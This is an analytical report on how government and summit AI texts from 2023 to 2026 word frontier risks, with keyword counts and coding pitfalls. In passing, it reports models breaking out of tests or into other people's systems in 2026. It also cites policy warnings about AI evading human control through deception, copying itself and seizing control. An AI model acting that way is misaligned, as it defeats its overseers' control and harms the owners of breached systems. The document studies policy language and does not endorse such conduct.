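India released the declaration a day late because the organisers wanted more signatures for wording they no longer intended to change. The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to 'maximise' signatories* quotes India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying there was "huge consensus" and the organisers were "just trying to maximise the number". The declaration had more than 70 signatories, and he hoped for over 80. He wouldn't tell reporters what the text contained, although delegations in Brussels had received it ten days earlier.

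The cover page of the 10 February copy calls the text "revised", so there must have been at least one earlier version, but none appears to be public. The best available evidence of what changed is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group. It reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons". It also notes that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech at the summit, is missing from the declaration. The firm writes that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure", but doesn't say whose.

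The organisers' documents support part of this account. India had called the relevant working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". This change makes it less likely that the declaration omits "safety" by accident.

The US seems the most likely source of the wording changes between the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Paris statement, which the US refused to sign, uses "governance" five times and repeatedly calls for AI to be "inclusive" and "sustainable". The New Delhi declaration, which the US endorsed, contains none of these words. A US negotiator might have asked for their removal, or Indian officials might have left them out because they expected the US to object. Another government might have objected first. No one appears to have reported publicly who asked for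 the changes.

The name changes don't prove that anyone removed frontier-risk language, either. "AI Safety Commons" would have been the name of a toolkit, and India's plans for the working group dealt mainly with auditing, bias and privacy. An earlier draft might have used "safety" more often without mentioning catastrophic harm.

The list of signatories also doesn't show which of them disagreed with other parts of the summit. DGA Group says the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld its support from some of the summit's other deliverables because it thought they duplicated the UN's work.

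### The American and British refusals

The US and the UK both declined to sign the Paris statement, but the reasons they gave point in different directions.

The UK complained that the text did too little. HRD, citing an interview with The Guardian, quoted a government spokesperson as saying it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The UK agreed with much of the statement and signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The prime minister's spokesperson was less specific, telling Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

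The US gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". This probably reflects the administration's thinking, but he wasn't explaining the refusal. The statement also imposes no regulation, so his objection may have been to its general direction or to its language on inclusivity and sustainability.

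Coding both refusals as "opposed to AI safety" would misclassify the British one, at least going by the UK's stated reasons. A government could refuse to sign a text because it wanted stronger language on security or because it wanted less international governance.

Both then endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The US endorsement is fairly easy to explain. The day before the declaration's release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration doesn't mention governance, promises respect for national sovereignty and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. On that reading, the US moved from refusing to endorsing because the text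 had changed, while its own position stayed roughly the same.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, drew a harsher conclusion. She told the news agency AFP that the wide endorsement, especially by the US, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). The AI researcher Stuart Russell was more positive. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped that countries would build binding ones on them. Both comments are consistent with a text that required very little of its signatories, and endorsing such a text shows almost nothing about how worried a government is.

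The British endorsement is harder to reconcile with what the UK had said a year earlier, when it refused to sign the Paris statement and objected that the text wasn't clear enough about global governance. By its own stated standards, the UK should also have refused to sign the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't discuss global governance and, on security, only calls for a better understanding of unspecified "potential security aspects".

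Perhaps the UK government had changed its standards, or its public reasons in Paris weren't its main ones. It may also have cared about staying close to the US, which refused to sign in Paris and endorsed the text in New Delhi. Before the Paris summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the US declined to sign, the UK should strongly consider declining too. Two matching decisions are weak evidence for this, though, and neither government appears to have published its reasons for endorsing the New Delhi text.

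News coverage can make that endorsement look more meaningful than it was. The AFP report describes the declaration as striking "a cautious tone" on risks "from misinformation and surveillance" to devastating new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these. A researcher who used the article instead of the text would think the UK and the US had endorsed a warning about biological weapons.

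### China's missing signature

China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but none of the three from Seoul. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the most detailed frontier-risk language of the series, but China's absence from its signatories doesn't by itself show that China objected to that language.

The other texts make this doubtful. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including its warning of "catastrophic" harm. It was also missing from the Seoul leaders' declaration, which contains no frontier-risk sentences for it to object to. The leaders' session was limited to ten countries and the EU, so China's absence may have had nothing to do with the wording. The published lists don't show whether a government refused to sign, didn't attend, or wasn't asked.

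Brazil and Ireland have the same record as China on the four main texts, and few people would interpret their absence from the Ministerial Statement as opposition to AI safety. Ireland was also represented indirectly, through the EU. A fair coding would mark all three as "not listed" and reserve "refused" for cases such as the US and the UK in Paris, where there is evidence that the country decided not to sign.

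The same caution applies to China's presence on a list. DGA Group describes Chinese participation in New Delhi as low, in contrast to a large American delegation, yet both countries endorsed the declaration. Leaving Seoul out of the series would add China, Brazil and Ireland to the constant panel, bringing it to 21 countries and the EU. The larger panel would show the same fall from Bletchley to Paris, but the series would lose the Seoul Ministerial Statement, where governments wrote most explicitly about losing control of AI.

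## Wording in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

Of the four countries, the United States offers the best comparison over time. Between 2023 and 2025, it dropped its warning that a model might escape human control but kept its passages on weapons and on testing frontier models. In the UK, Canada and Australia, the documents from 2023 and 2024 deal mostly with regulation or the conduct of companies, and the later ones mostly with growth, so differences in wording are hard to interpret.

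The counts below cover only the short American texts of 2026. The comparison of longer documents is based on their decisive passages, and a full count by two coders could change some results.

### Biden's order and Trump's plan

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and in July 2025 his administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Both documents came from the White House, cover AI as a whole and give tasks to federal agencies, but they differ in legal force. The order instructed agencies and required some companies to report to the government, while the plan is a list of recommended actions.

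| Category | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or severe harm | Models that help people make CBRN weapons or carry out powerful cyber attacks | Frontier models and cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and harmful pathogens |
| Loss of control | Models that evade human control; self-replication | No equivalent warning |
| Safety testing | Companies report the results of tests on their most capable models | Government evaluates frontier models together with developers |
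| Generic safety language | Prominent, and part of the order's title | Present, often about protecting AI systems from attackers |

The order's most specific warning is in its definitions. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that could pose a serious risk to security, and gives three examples of such a risk: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example counts as loss of control under the codebook. A researcher who read only the order's opening statement of principles would miss all three.

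The plan's section on evaluating frontier models warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose "novel national security risks", and names cyber attacks and CBRN weapons. Another section covers the use of AI to make pathogens. These passages meet the definitions of severe harm and safety testing about as clearly as any in the order.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a section on research, where it acknowledges that developers often can't explain or predict what a frontier model does and recommends work on "AI control systems". A strict coder wouldn't count this, because the stated worry is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan doesn't warn that people might be unable to stop a model. A more lenient coder might count it, in which case none of the three frontier-risk categories would have fallen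 to zero.

Either document could have the higher rate of frontier-risk sentences. Large parts of the order are about privacy, civil rights, workers and immigration, and the plan has long passages on energy, chips and exports. Because the order is much longer, the plan could match its rate with fewer frontier-risk sentences.

Kraus acknowledged that the plan addresses some risks but highlighted its hostility to regulation. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and criticizes "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". It also recommends removing misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's guide to managing AI risk. Removing these topics, none of which is a frontier risk, would lower a count of "risk" or "harm" in federal documents without changing the passages on weapons.

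An executive order could instead be compared with another executive order, but a shared legal form does not make two documents comparable. The most recent candidate, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is about what to call the technology. It has no frontier-risk sentences, so the comparison would show a misleading drop to zero.

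### What the US published in 2026

On 20 February 2026, while the New Delhi declaration was still waiting for more signatures, the US and India released a separate declaration. According to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), the two governments agreed on an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". That wording fits none of the four categories. The White House's account of the same week, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), is meant to promote exports, so it is unlikely to contain warnings about AI.

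In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked Trump to release the unpublished voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June. The framework covers how the federal government reviews frontier AI systems, a process the signatories described as confidential. It could easily contain more about dangerous capabilities than anything else the US government wrote that year. A dataset should record the framework as missing rather than as zero, because a zero would treat its secrecy as evidence that the government was indifferent to these risks.

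The *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is public, but AGORA lists it as a proposal subject to change. It cannot yet be part of a matched pair, because both documents in a pair must be final.

Three texts from one week in late September are short enough to count by hand. The first row covers only the sentences about the new dialogue with China and the channel for reporting incidents. The second row covers the sentences of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that the press quoted, which make up most of the accord.

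| Text | Words | "risk" | "safety" | "frontier" | "catastrophic" or "severe" | "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy" | Frontier-risk sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with China, 25 September | 44 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accord, 29 September | about 260 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Order on terminology, 29 September | 655 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out rates because they would be misleading for such short passages. One use of "risk" in 44 words is a rate of 22.7 per 1,000, higher than the Bletchley Declaration's 15.9. The order, the longest of the three passages, uses "frontier" twice, once in the phrase "pushing the technological frontier forward". Its rate of 3.1 per 1,000 is almost the same as that of the Seoul leaders' declaration, and neither text contains a warning.

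### The White House Accord

Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures. The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
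2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. An outside auditor or evaluator
4. A committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's first layer, under which each company will monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company will also make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

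Under the codebook, this counts as safety testing because it commits someone to watch frontier models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Coders could disagree about whether it also counts as loss of control. A model that breaks into a system against its developer's wishes is not under reliable direction, which would satisfy the EU's wording. But the signatories never mention that people might be unable to correct the model or shut it down, so a strict coder would mark only safety testing.

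A literal search for the codebook's terms misses this sentence. The list has "misalign\*", "biological weapon\*" and "chemical weapon\*", but the signatories wrote "alignment", "biosecurity" and "chemical threats". Even "control" doesn't match, because the text has only the plural. Accepting the plural gives seven results in the quoted sentences, all about corporate controls of the kind an auditor checks. The search would then find the most relevant sentence in the Accord, but because of a word unrelated to its relevance.

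Press copies of the Accord also differ slightly. The Western Journal has "its models", while The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* has "their models". The Tribune's article, from the news agency ANI, also gives the document a different title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and says that companies "must" implement the four layers. The quoted text doesn't contain that "must", and the agreement is voluntary, so a coder working from the article would record an obligation that the companies didn't accept.

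Although the president signed the Accord, nearly all of its promises are ones that companies made about themselves, so it belongs in the company series. Its natural predecessor there is the set of voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, in which they promised to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for a model's capacity to copy itself. The Accord covers most of the same risks, but it omits self-replication and adds unauthorized hacking. On that comparison, the risks named have hardly changed in three years, although the 2026 text is far less detailed.

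### The dialogue with China

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Neither phrase specifies a danger. An incident could be a model attacking another country's power grid or a chatbot outage, so the quoted text contains no frontier-risk sentences under the codebook.

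Xi was more explicit. He called for AI development to stay "always under human control", according to the AFP report carried in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bahrain's strategy contains almost the same principle, which the codebook classifies as generic safety language. Xi's remark has to be classified the same way, even though a remark about human control at the White House sounds weightier than a line in a strategy.

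Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

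Counting documents would therefore turn up nothing, and would also create a false contrast with Biden. Kraus mentions that Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI in nuclear decisions, and the White House included that agreement in its written account of their November 2024 meeting. Bessent described the 2026 understanding as covering a wider range of military action, but it doesn't exist in writing. It is sensible to keep spoken remarks in a separate file and to mention in the results that there are some.

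### How "super intelligence" escapes a 2023 dictionary

The September order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* traces the change to Trump's speech at the UN on 22 September. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers websites, reports, policy documents and official correspondence. It doesn't require agencies to alter existing regulations, contracts or presidential actions. In theory, American federal documents therefore switch from the old terms to the new ones at the end of September 2026.

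The break affects some searches much more than others. Suppose an agency's guidance mentioned "AI safety" 12 times in August, and the agency changed every instance to "SI safety" in October. The count for "AI safety" would fall from 12 to zero even if the agency's views had not changed. The search terms in the codebook above would still work because none of them contains "AI". For example, "catastroph\*" matches a warning about catastrophic harm whatever the technology is called.

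Researchers will also miss new documents before coding begins if they build a collection by searching a government website for "artificial intelligence", or if they use a program that keeps only the paragraphs of a long budget or defence strategy that mention AI.

The dictionary should list "super intelligence" and "SI" as synonyms for AI rather than as frontier terms, because the order currently defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition includes even a program that sorts post. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning may change again.

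The term already had an established meaning before Trump adopted it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* quotes the marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé, who defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Researchers have warned about superintelligence in this sense for years. A dictionary built in 2023 might well include the word as a sign of concern about extreme risk, but by late 2026 it would match announcements about passport renewal.

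Researchers usually write "superintelligence" as one word and the order uses two, but spelling doesn't reliably distinguish the two uses, so someone has to read each result. One VOA article, for example, uses the single word both in Meta executive Alexandr Wang's warning about losing control of machines far smarter than people and in its account of Trump's promise not to "stifle" the technology.

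"SI" is worse because it also stands for the International System of Units. The National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the American institute that tests frontier models, but it is also the country's authority on measurement, so "SI" appears throughout its pages in the older sense.

The new vocabulary has spread to reports of what other governments said. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes a translation in which the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman Mao Ning, at a briefing on 16 November, called "artificial intelligence" a shared asset of humanity. VOA, an American government broadcaster, paraphrased her remarks at the same briefing as being about "SI" in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A researcher who relied on VOA's version might conclude that Beijing had adopted Washington's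 term.

Mao was answering a question about the San Francisco Declaration, which the US, the UK, Australia and seven other countries had signed the day before. Tseng reports that, according to a footnote in the declaration, some signers still say "artificial intelligence". Britain and Australia have therefore endorsed a text that uses the new term, so searching only American documents would not be enough.

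### Whether the language returned after the summer

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken out of tests or into other people's systems. Mascellino connects the Accord's wording on hacking with those disclosures, and counts four cases at Anthropic and incidents at Meta and OpenAI. If frontier-risk language returned to American documents as a result, it should appear in texts from late September onwards.

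They show it only in the sentence about the first layer of controls. The order signed on the same day and the fact sheet on China have no such sentence. From the passages that VOA and Tseng quote, the San Francisco Declaration appears to be about protecting technology and infrastructure from hostile governments and thieves. The danger it describes is that people might steal AI, rather than what AI itself might do. The declaration would still score well on a crude count of generic safety language, because one of its proposed working groups would deal with "safe harbors" and "security hubs".

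Trump's remarks changed more than the documents did. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, back in Washington, he told reporters "it may be too super" and said he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of the guardrails. These remarks suggest some concern about the technology itself, which is mostly absent from his administration's written texts from those weeks. But they are too vague to code as catastrophe, loss of control or testing.

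Two of the three categories, weapons and testing, had never left American policy documents, so "returned" is also the wrong word for them. The Action Plan had warned about weapons and recommended testing a year before the incidents. Only loss of control had disappeared, and the Accord's phrase about models that act in unintended ways is a partial, cautious replacement for the 2023 order's language on deception.

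### The United Kingdom

The British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, described how existing regulators should handle AI. It mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. The government's discussion papers on frontier AI, published that October just before the Bletchley summit, were mainly about the technology's dangers.

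The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 has 50 recommendations, mostly on computing power, data, skills and adoption. It still supports further research by the AI Safety Institute, including model evaluation. Unsurprisingly for a plan about growth, it has no account of how people could lose control of AI like the one in the October papers.

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, had been the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and had helped to organise it. The government wrote its most alarming papers for that summit, and 14 months later it published his plan for economic opportunity. The difference in wording needn't mean that he had changed his mind.

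Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, mentioned safety when he introduced the plan. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes his hope that Britain would lead in seizing AI's opportunities "as we have done on AI safety". The phrase counts as generic safety language, and Kyle used it to cite Britain's past record as a credential.

The National AI Strategy of 2021 is more like the 2025 plan than any of the 2023 papers are. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its regulatory concerns were mainly bias, transparency and jobs, but a section near the end proposed work on catastrophic dangers. There the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. (A search for "misalign\*" misses this phrase, as it missed "alignment" in the Accord.) The 2025 plan contains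 no equivalent, so comparing the two documents would show a fall in loss-of-control language. But the 2021 strategy predates the period in which governments are supposed to have retreated, and a different party was in power when it was published.

Starting the British series in 2021 would also bring in a policy paper of July 2022 that, according to Ritchie and colleagues, asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The series would then probably show little frontier-risk language before 2023, a sharp rise that year and a decline afterwards. Kraus found a similar pattern in the G7's texts.

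Two older British examples show why coders need to record stance and keep speeches separate. In 2018 a House of Lords committee dismissed the extreme risk of "superintelligent machines", saying that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He was at least half joking, and he described human extinction without using any term in the coding dictionary.

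The San Francisco Declaration is recent and has a British signature, but it is a joint text, so it can't substitute for a national document.

### Canada

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. It gave C$125 million to a research programme built around institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The government renewed the strategy in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The original strategy is a poor baseline for language about frontier AI because it is older than the large language models that the Bletchley signatories had in mind. Almost any later Canadian strategy that mentioned frontier AI would show an increase in such language, regardless of how much concern it expressed.

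In September 2023, the Canadian government published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The code asks them to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, and to test their systems adversarially for vulnerabilities. A strict coder would hesitate to mark this as safety testing, because a vulnerability could be a way to extract instructions for a weapon or a way to make a customer service chatbot swear. A search for "oversight" finds the code's principle of "human oversight and monitoring", but this counts as generic safety language because it is a recommendation about good practice.

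The code is guidance for companies, so comparing it with a later national strategy would repeat the mistake of comparing the British white paper with the Opportunities Action Plan.

Canada's AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025–2027 covers how civil servants use AI in their own work, so privacy and training are much more relevant to it than pathogens. It could also be mistaken for a national AI strategy because the word "strategy" and the date both fit.

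The Paris call of November 2026 is Canada's clearest recent statement on the subject, but it can't be the second document in a Canadian pair either, because it's a joint text.

### Australia

Australia has more documents from 2023 to 2026 than Canada, but as with Canada, not all of them are national strategies. The government published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, in June 2023 and an interim response in January 2024. In September 2024 it published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and in December 2025 it released the National AI Plan.

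The first three are consultation papers or responses to a consultation. They sometimes mention a danger without giving the government's own view of it, which strategies rarely do. For example, officials ask the public whether the most capable models need special rules, and the interim response summarises about 500 submissions, some from people worried about extreme risks. The codebook's instruction to record stance covers dismissals, but for Australia it also needs a code for reported views. Without one, governments that consult widely will look more alarmed than those that don't.

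A dictionary would also make errors on the proposals paper. One of the paper's ten guardrails requires organisations to "enable human control or intervention in an AI system", and another requires them to test models and systems. A search finds both "control" and "test", but neither guardrail describes a dangerous capability, and the guardrails apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and medical care as well as to general-purpose models. Under the strict rules, the sentence on control is generic safety language, and the one on testing counts only if the surrounding text shows that it concerns frontier models.

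The National AI Plan has three goals: capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading its benefits and keeping Australians safe. The third goal includes an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test emerging capabilities. A coder could count that as safety testing of frontier AI, unless applying a strict standard that requires the text to state the danger. The plan devotes a much smaller share of its text to risk than the guardrails paper does, because two of its three goals are about other subjects.

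Australia does have two documents of the same kind to compare, because it published an AI Action Plan in June 2021. That plan aimed for business adoption, talent, solutions to national problems, and leadership in "responsible and trusted" AI, which is generic safety language. Going by these passages, frontier-risk language would be steady or slightly higher in 2025, depending on how the coder treats the new institute. The consultation papers suggest the opposite direction. As in Britain, though, the earlier document dates from 2021, so the comparison cannot isolate a retreat that began after 2023.

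### Classification of the four countries

| Country | Documents | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive Order 14110 (2023); AI Action Plan (2025) | Fallen on loss of control; steady on severe harm and testing | Nearest to a matched pair, though one is an order and the other a plan. The classes rest on whether passages are present, since neither has a full count. |
| United Kingdom | White paper and frontier AI papers (2023); AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | Not comparable | Papers on regulation and danger against a plan for growth. The 2021 strategy is closer in kind but too early. |
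| Canada | National strategy (2017) and voluntary code (2023); later strategies | Not comparable | The first strategy predates frontier AI as a policy subject, and the code is guidance for companies. |
| Australia | Consultation papers (2023–2024); National AI Plan (2025) | Not comparable | Consultation papers contain questions and other people's views. The 2021 plan is closer in kind but too early. |

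## Wording in the EU, Asia and Africa

Outside the four English-speaking countries, there is even less evidence of a general retreat from frontier-risk language. The European Commission's AI plans had almost no such language in early 2024, so later plans had little to drop. Of the governments considered here, China published the two most closely matched documents, and the second gives more prominence to losing control of AI than the first. Most African governments seem to have written little or nothing about frontier risk in their strategies.

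The counts below cover only the Commission's documents. For France and the Asian countries, the comparison again rests on the decisive passages.

### The European Commission's plans

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes its plans as communications, which have no legal force. The three compared here are the *Communication on boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (January 2024), the *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025) and the *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025). All three are mainly about investment, computing power, skills and the spread of AI through the economy, so they make a better series than the British or Australian documents.

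The table leaves out headings and footnotes. For the Apply AI Strategy, it also leaves out the conclusion and annexes. The word totals are estimates, so the rates per 1,000 words (in brackets) are approximate.

| Text | Words | "risk" | "safety" | "trustworthy" | "frontier" | Frontier-risk sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups communication, January 2024 | 8,500 | 7 (0.8) | 7 (0.8) | 12 (1.4) | 0 | 1 (0.1) |
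| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | 9,500 | 4 (0.4) | 2 (0.2) | 5 (0.5) | 5 (0.5) | 0 |
| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | 8,000 | 9 (1.1) | 8 (1.0) | 4 (0.5) | 16 (2.0) | 0 |

The one frontier-risk sentence is in a passage on biotechnology, where the European Commission wrote that rules on cybersecurity and privacy would help limit misuse "in contexts like biowarfare". The codebook's search term "biological weapon\*" doesn't match it. A strict coder could also reject it, because it isn't clear whether the technology open to misuse is AI or biotechnology.

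The fall from one sentence to none means very little, and the Commission's count is most fairly described as steady and close to zero. If the Commission wrote one such sentence every 8,500 words on average, and the sentences occurred at random, two later plans totalling 17,500 words would contain none about 13% of the time. A more generous coder might add the 2024 sentence on cybercriminals who use generative AI and two from the Apply AI Strategy on terrorism and sabotage, which would make the series 2, 0, 2.

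The word "frontier" goes from no uses to 16, and none of its 21 uses in the two later plans is part of a warning. In April 2025 the European Commission wanted European innovators to train frontier models on public supercomputers. It expected the next generation of these models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence, which it presented as a goal for Europe. The British government had used "artificial general intelligence" in 2021 for a long-term danger, so a dictionary that counts the term as a sign of concern would misclassify the Commission's plan.

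By October, the European Commission was describing frontier AI as "a strategic asset" and noting the expectation that frontier models could bring military superiority. It mentioned safety alongside frontier AI in three sentences, one of which promised research on "safe and secure frontier AI". These sentences count as generic safety language because the Commission named nothing that might go wrong.

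Uses of "trustworthy" fell from 12 to 4 over the same period. The startups communication has "trustworthy" in its title, so a high count there is unsurprising.

Word searches could produce several smaller errors in these texts. The closest match to "loss of control" in the three plans is a sentence about farmers, who hesitate to use AI partly because they fear losing control over their decisions. This is a small-scale version of handing decisions to machines, not a frontier risk. The word "de-risk", meaning to make an investment safer, adds one to the 2024 count of "risk", but the 2025 plan has "derisking" without the hyphen, so a whole-word search misses it. The 2024 communication mentions "Testing and Experimentation" facilities six times, but these are places where companies try out AI for hospitals, farms, factories and cities.

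The same communication also appears under the title *Boosting startups and innovation in trustworthy artificial intelligence* (European Commission, 2024), so a collection assembled by title could include it twice. The Commission wrote in the closing lines that "this race will definitely be to the swift".

In her State of the Union address of September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Four months later, the Commission cited that address in the startups communication, but only for her promise to open supercomputers to start-ups. The Commission had left the warning out of its investment plans from the start, so using the speech as the starting point for a comparison with a 2025 plan would wrongly suggest a retreat between 2023 and 2025.

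Measuring legal texts would produce a third result. The EU's explicit wording on loss of control is in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. Golpayegani and colleagues found that the emphasis on risk in their collection of EU documents stayed consistent before and after the Act, but the collection includes none of the Commission's investment plans, where risk seems to be a marginal theme.

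Two other Commission texts don't extend the series. *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), a European Commission press release, also announces a "Frontier AI Grand Challenge", a competition to develop large European models. According to the release, the endorsement reaffirmed the EU's commitment to stronger global AI governance, a subject the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention.

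The other text is an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. The Record quotes its complaint that access to frontier models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". The Commission accepted that companies might restrict access for safety reasons. As with the G7's Evian statement, counting uses of "frontier" can't separate concern about access from concern about safety. The plan is also much narrower than the Apply AI Strategy, so it isn't a successor.

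### France

France is the only EU member state that has hosted one of the summits. It published a national AI strategy in 2018 and began a second phase in 2021. In March 2024 an expert commission gave the government 25 recommendations, largely about investment, computing power and training. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, later led the preparations for the Paris summit. The government presented a third phase of the strategy around the time of that summit, in February 2025.

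The expert report is the closest of these in date to the Bletchley summit, but the government didn't write it and was free to ignore it. The 2021 phase is official but too early to show what happened after 2023, so France has no matched pair.

Translation could also distort the French result. Ten days before the Paris summit, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and *sécurité* of AI. Like the German *Sicherheit*, *sécurité* can mean either safety or security, and translating it as "security" would make France seem to agree with Britain's new name for its own institute.

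### China's international and domestic documents

Chinese government wording on loss of control can appear to have increased, stayed the same or disappeared, depending on which documents are chosen. The table covers five documents, and the translations from Chinese in the third and fifth rows are literal.

| Document | Issuer and audience | Wording on control | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Central government, for other countries | Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Generic safety language |
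| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | National cybersecurity standards committee, for developers and users | AI could end up "attempting to seize control from humans" | Loss of control |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Central government, for other countries | *Anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"), as a principle | Generic safety language |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | State Council, for Chinese ministries and provinces | No warning about control; the named risks include opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination | None of the frontier-risk categories |
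| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Same standards committee | *Fangfan shikong* ("guard against loss of control"), as a principle | Loss of control |

The two international documents are coded the same way. In both, the government asked for AI that people can control but didn't describe how they might lose that control, so both count as generic safety language, like Xi's remark at the White House. The 2023 initiative also calls for stopping terrorists and organized criminals from misusing AI. A generous coder might count that as severe harm, and the international series would then show a small fall.

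Frontier-risk language increased between the two versions of the safety framework. In the first, the committee listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. It also warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Seoul ministers had described much the same dangers four months earlier in a statement that China did not sign. This is further evidence that China's missing signature shouldn't be read as an objection to the statement's wording.

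In the second version, preventing loss of control became one of the framework's guiding principles, and the committee connected loss of control with threats to human survival. Because the same committee wrote both versions for the same purpose, they are a closer match than Biden's executive order and Trump's action plan. The comparison is still limited, because it starts in 2024 and a standards committee has less authority than the State Council, China's cabinet.

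The AI Plus opinions are a development plan with targets for adopting AI across the economy. Their natural predecessor is the State Council's 2017 plan, which Albous and colleagues describe as stressing controllable and reliable AI. That plan is much too old to be a baseline for frontier AI, and its language on control is generic.

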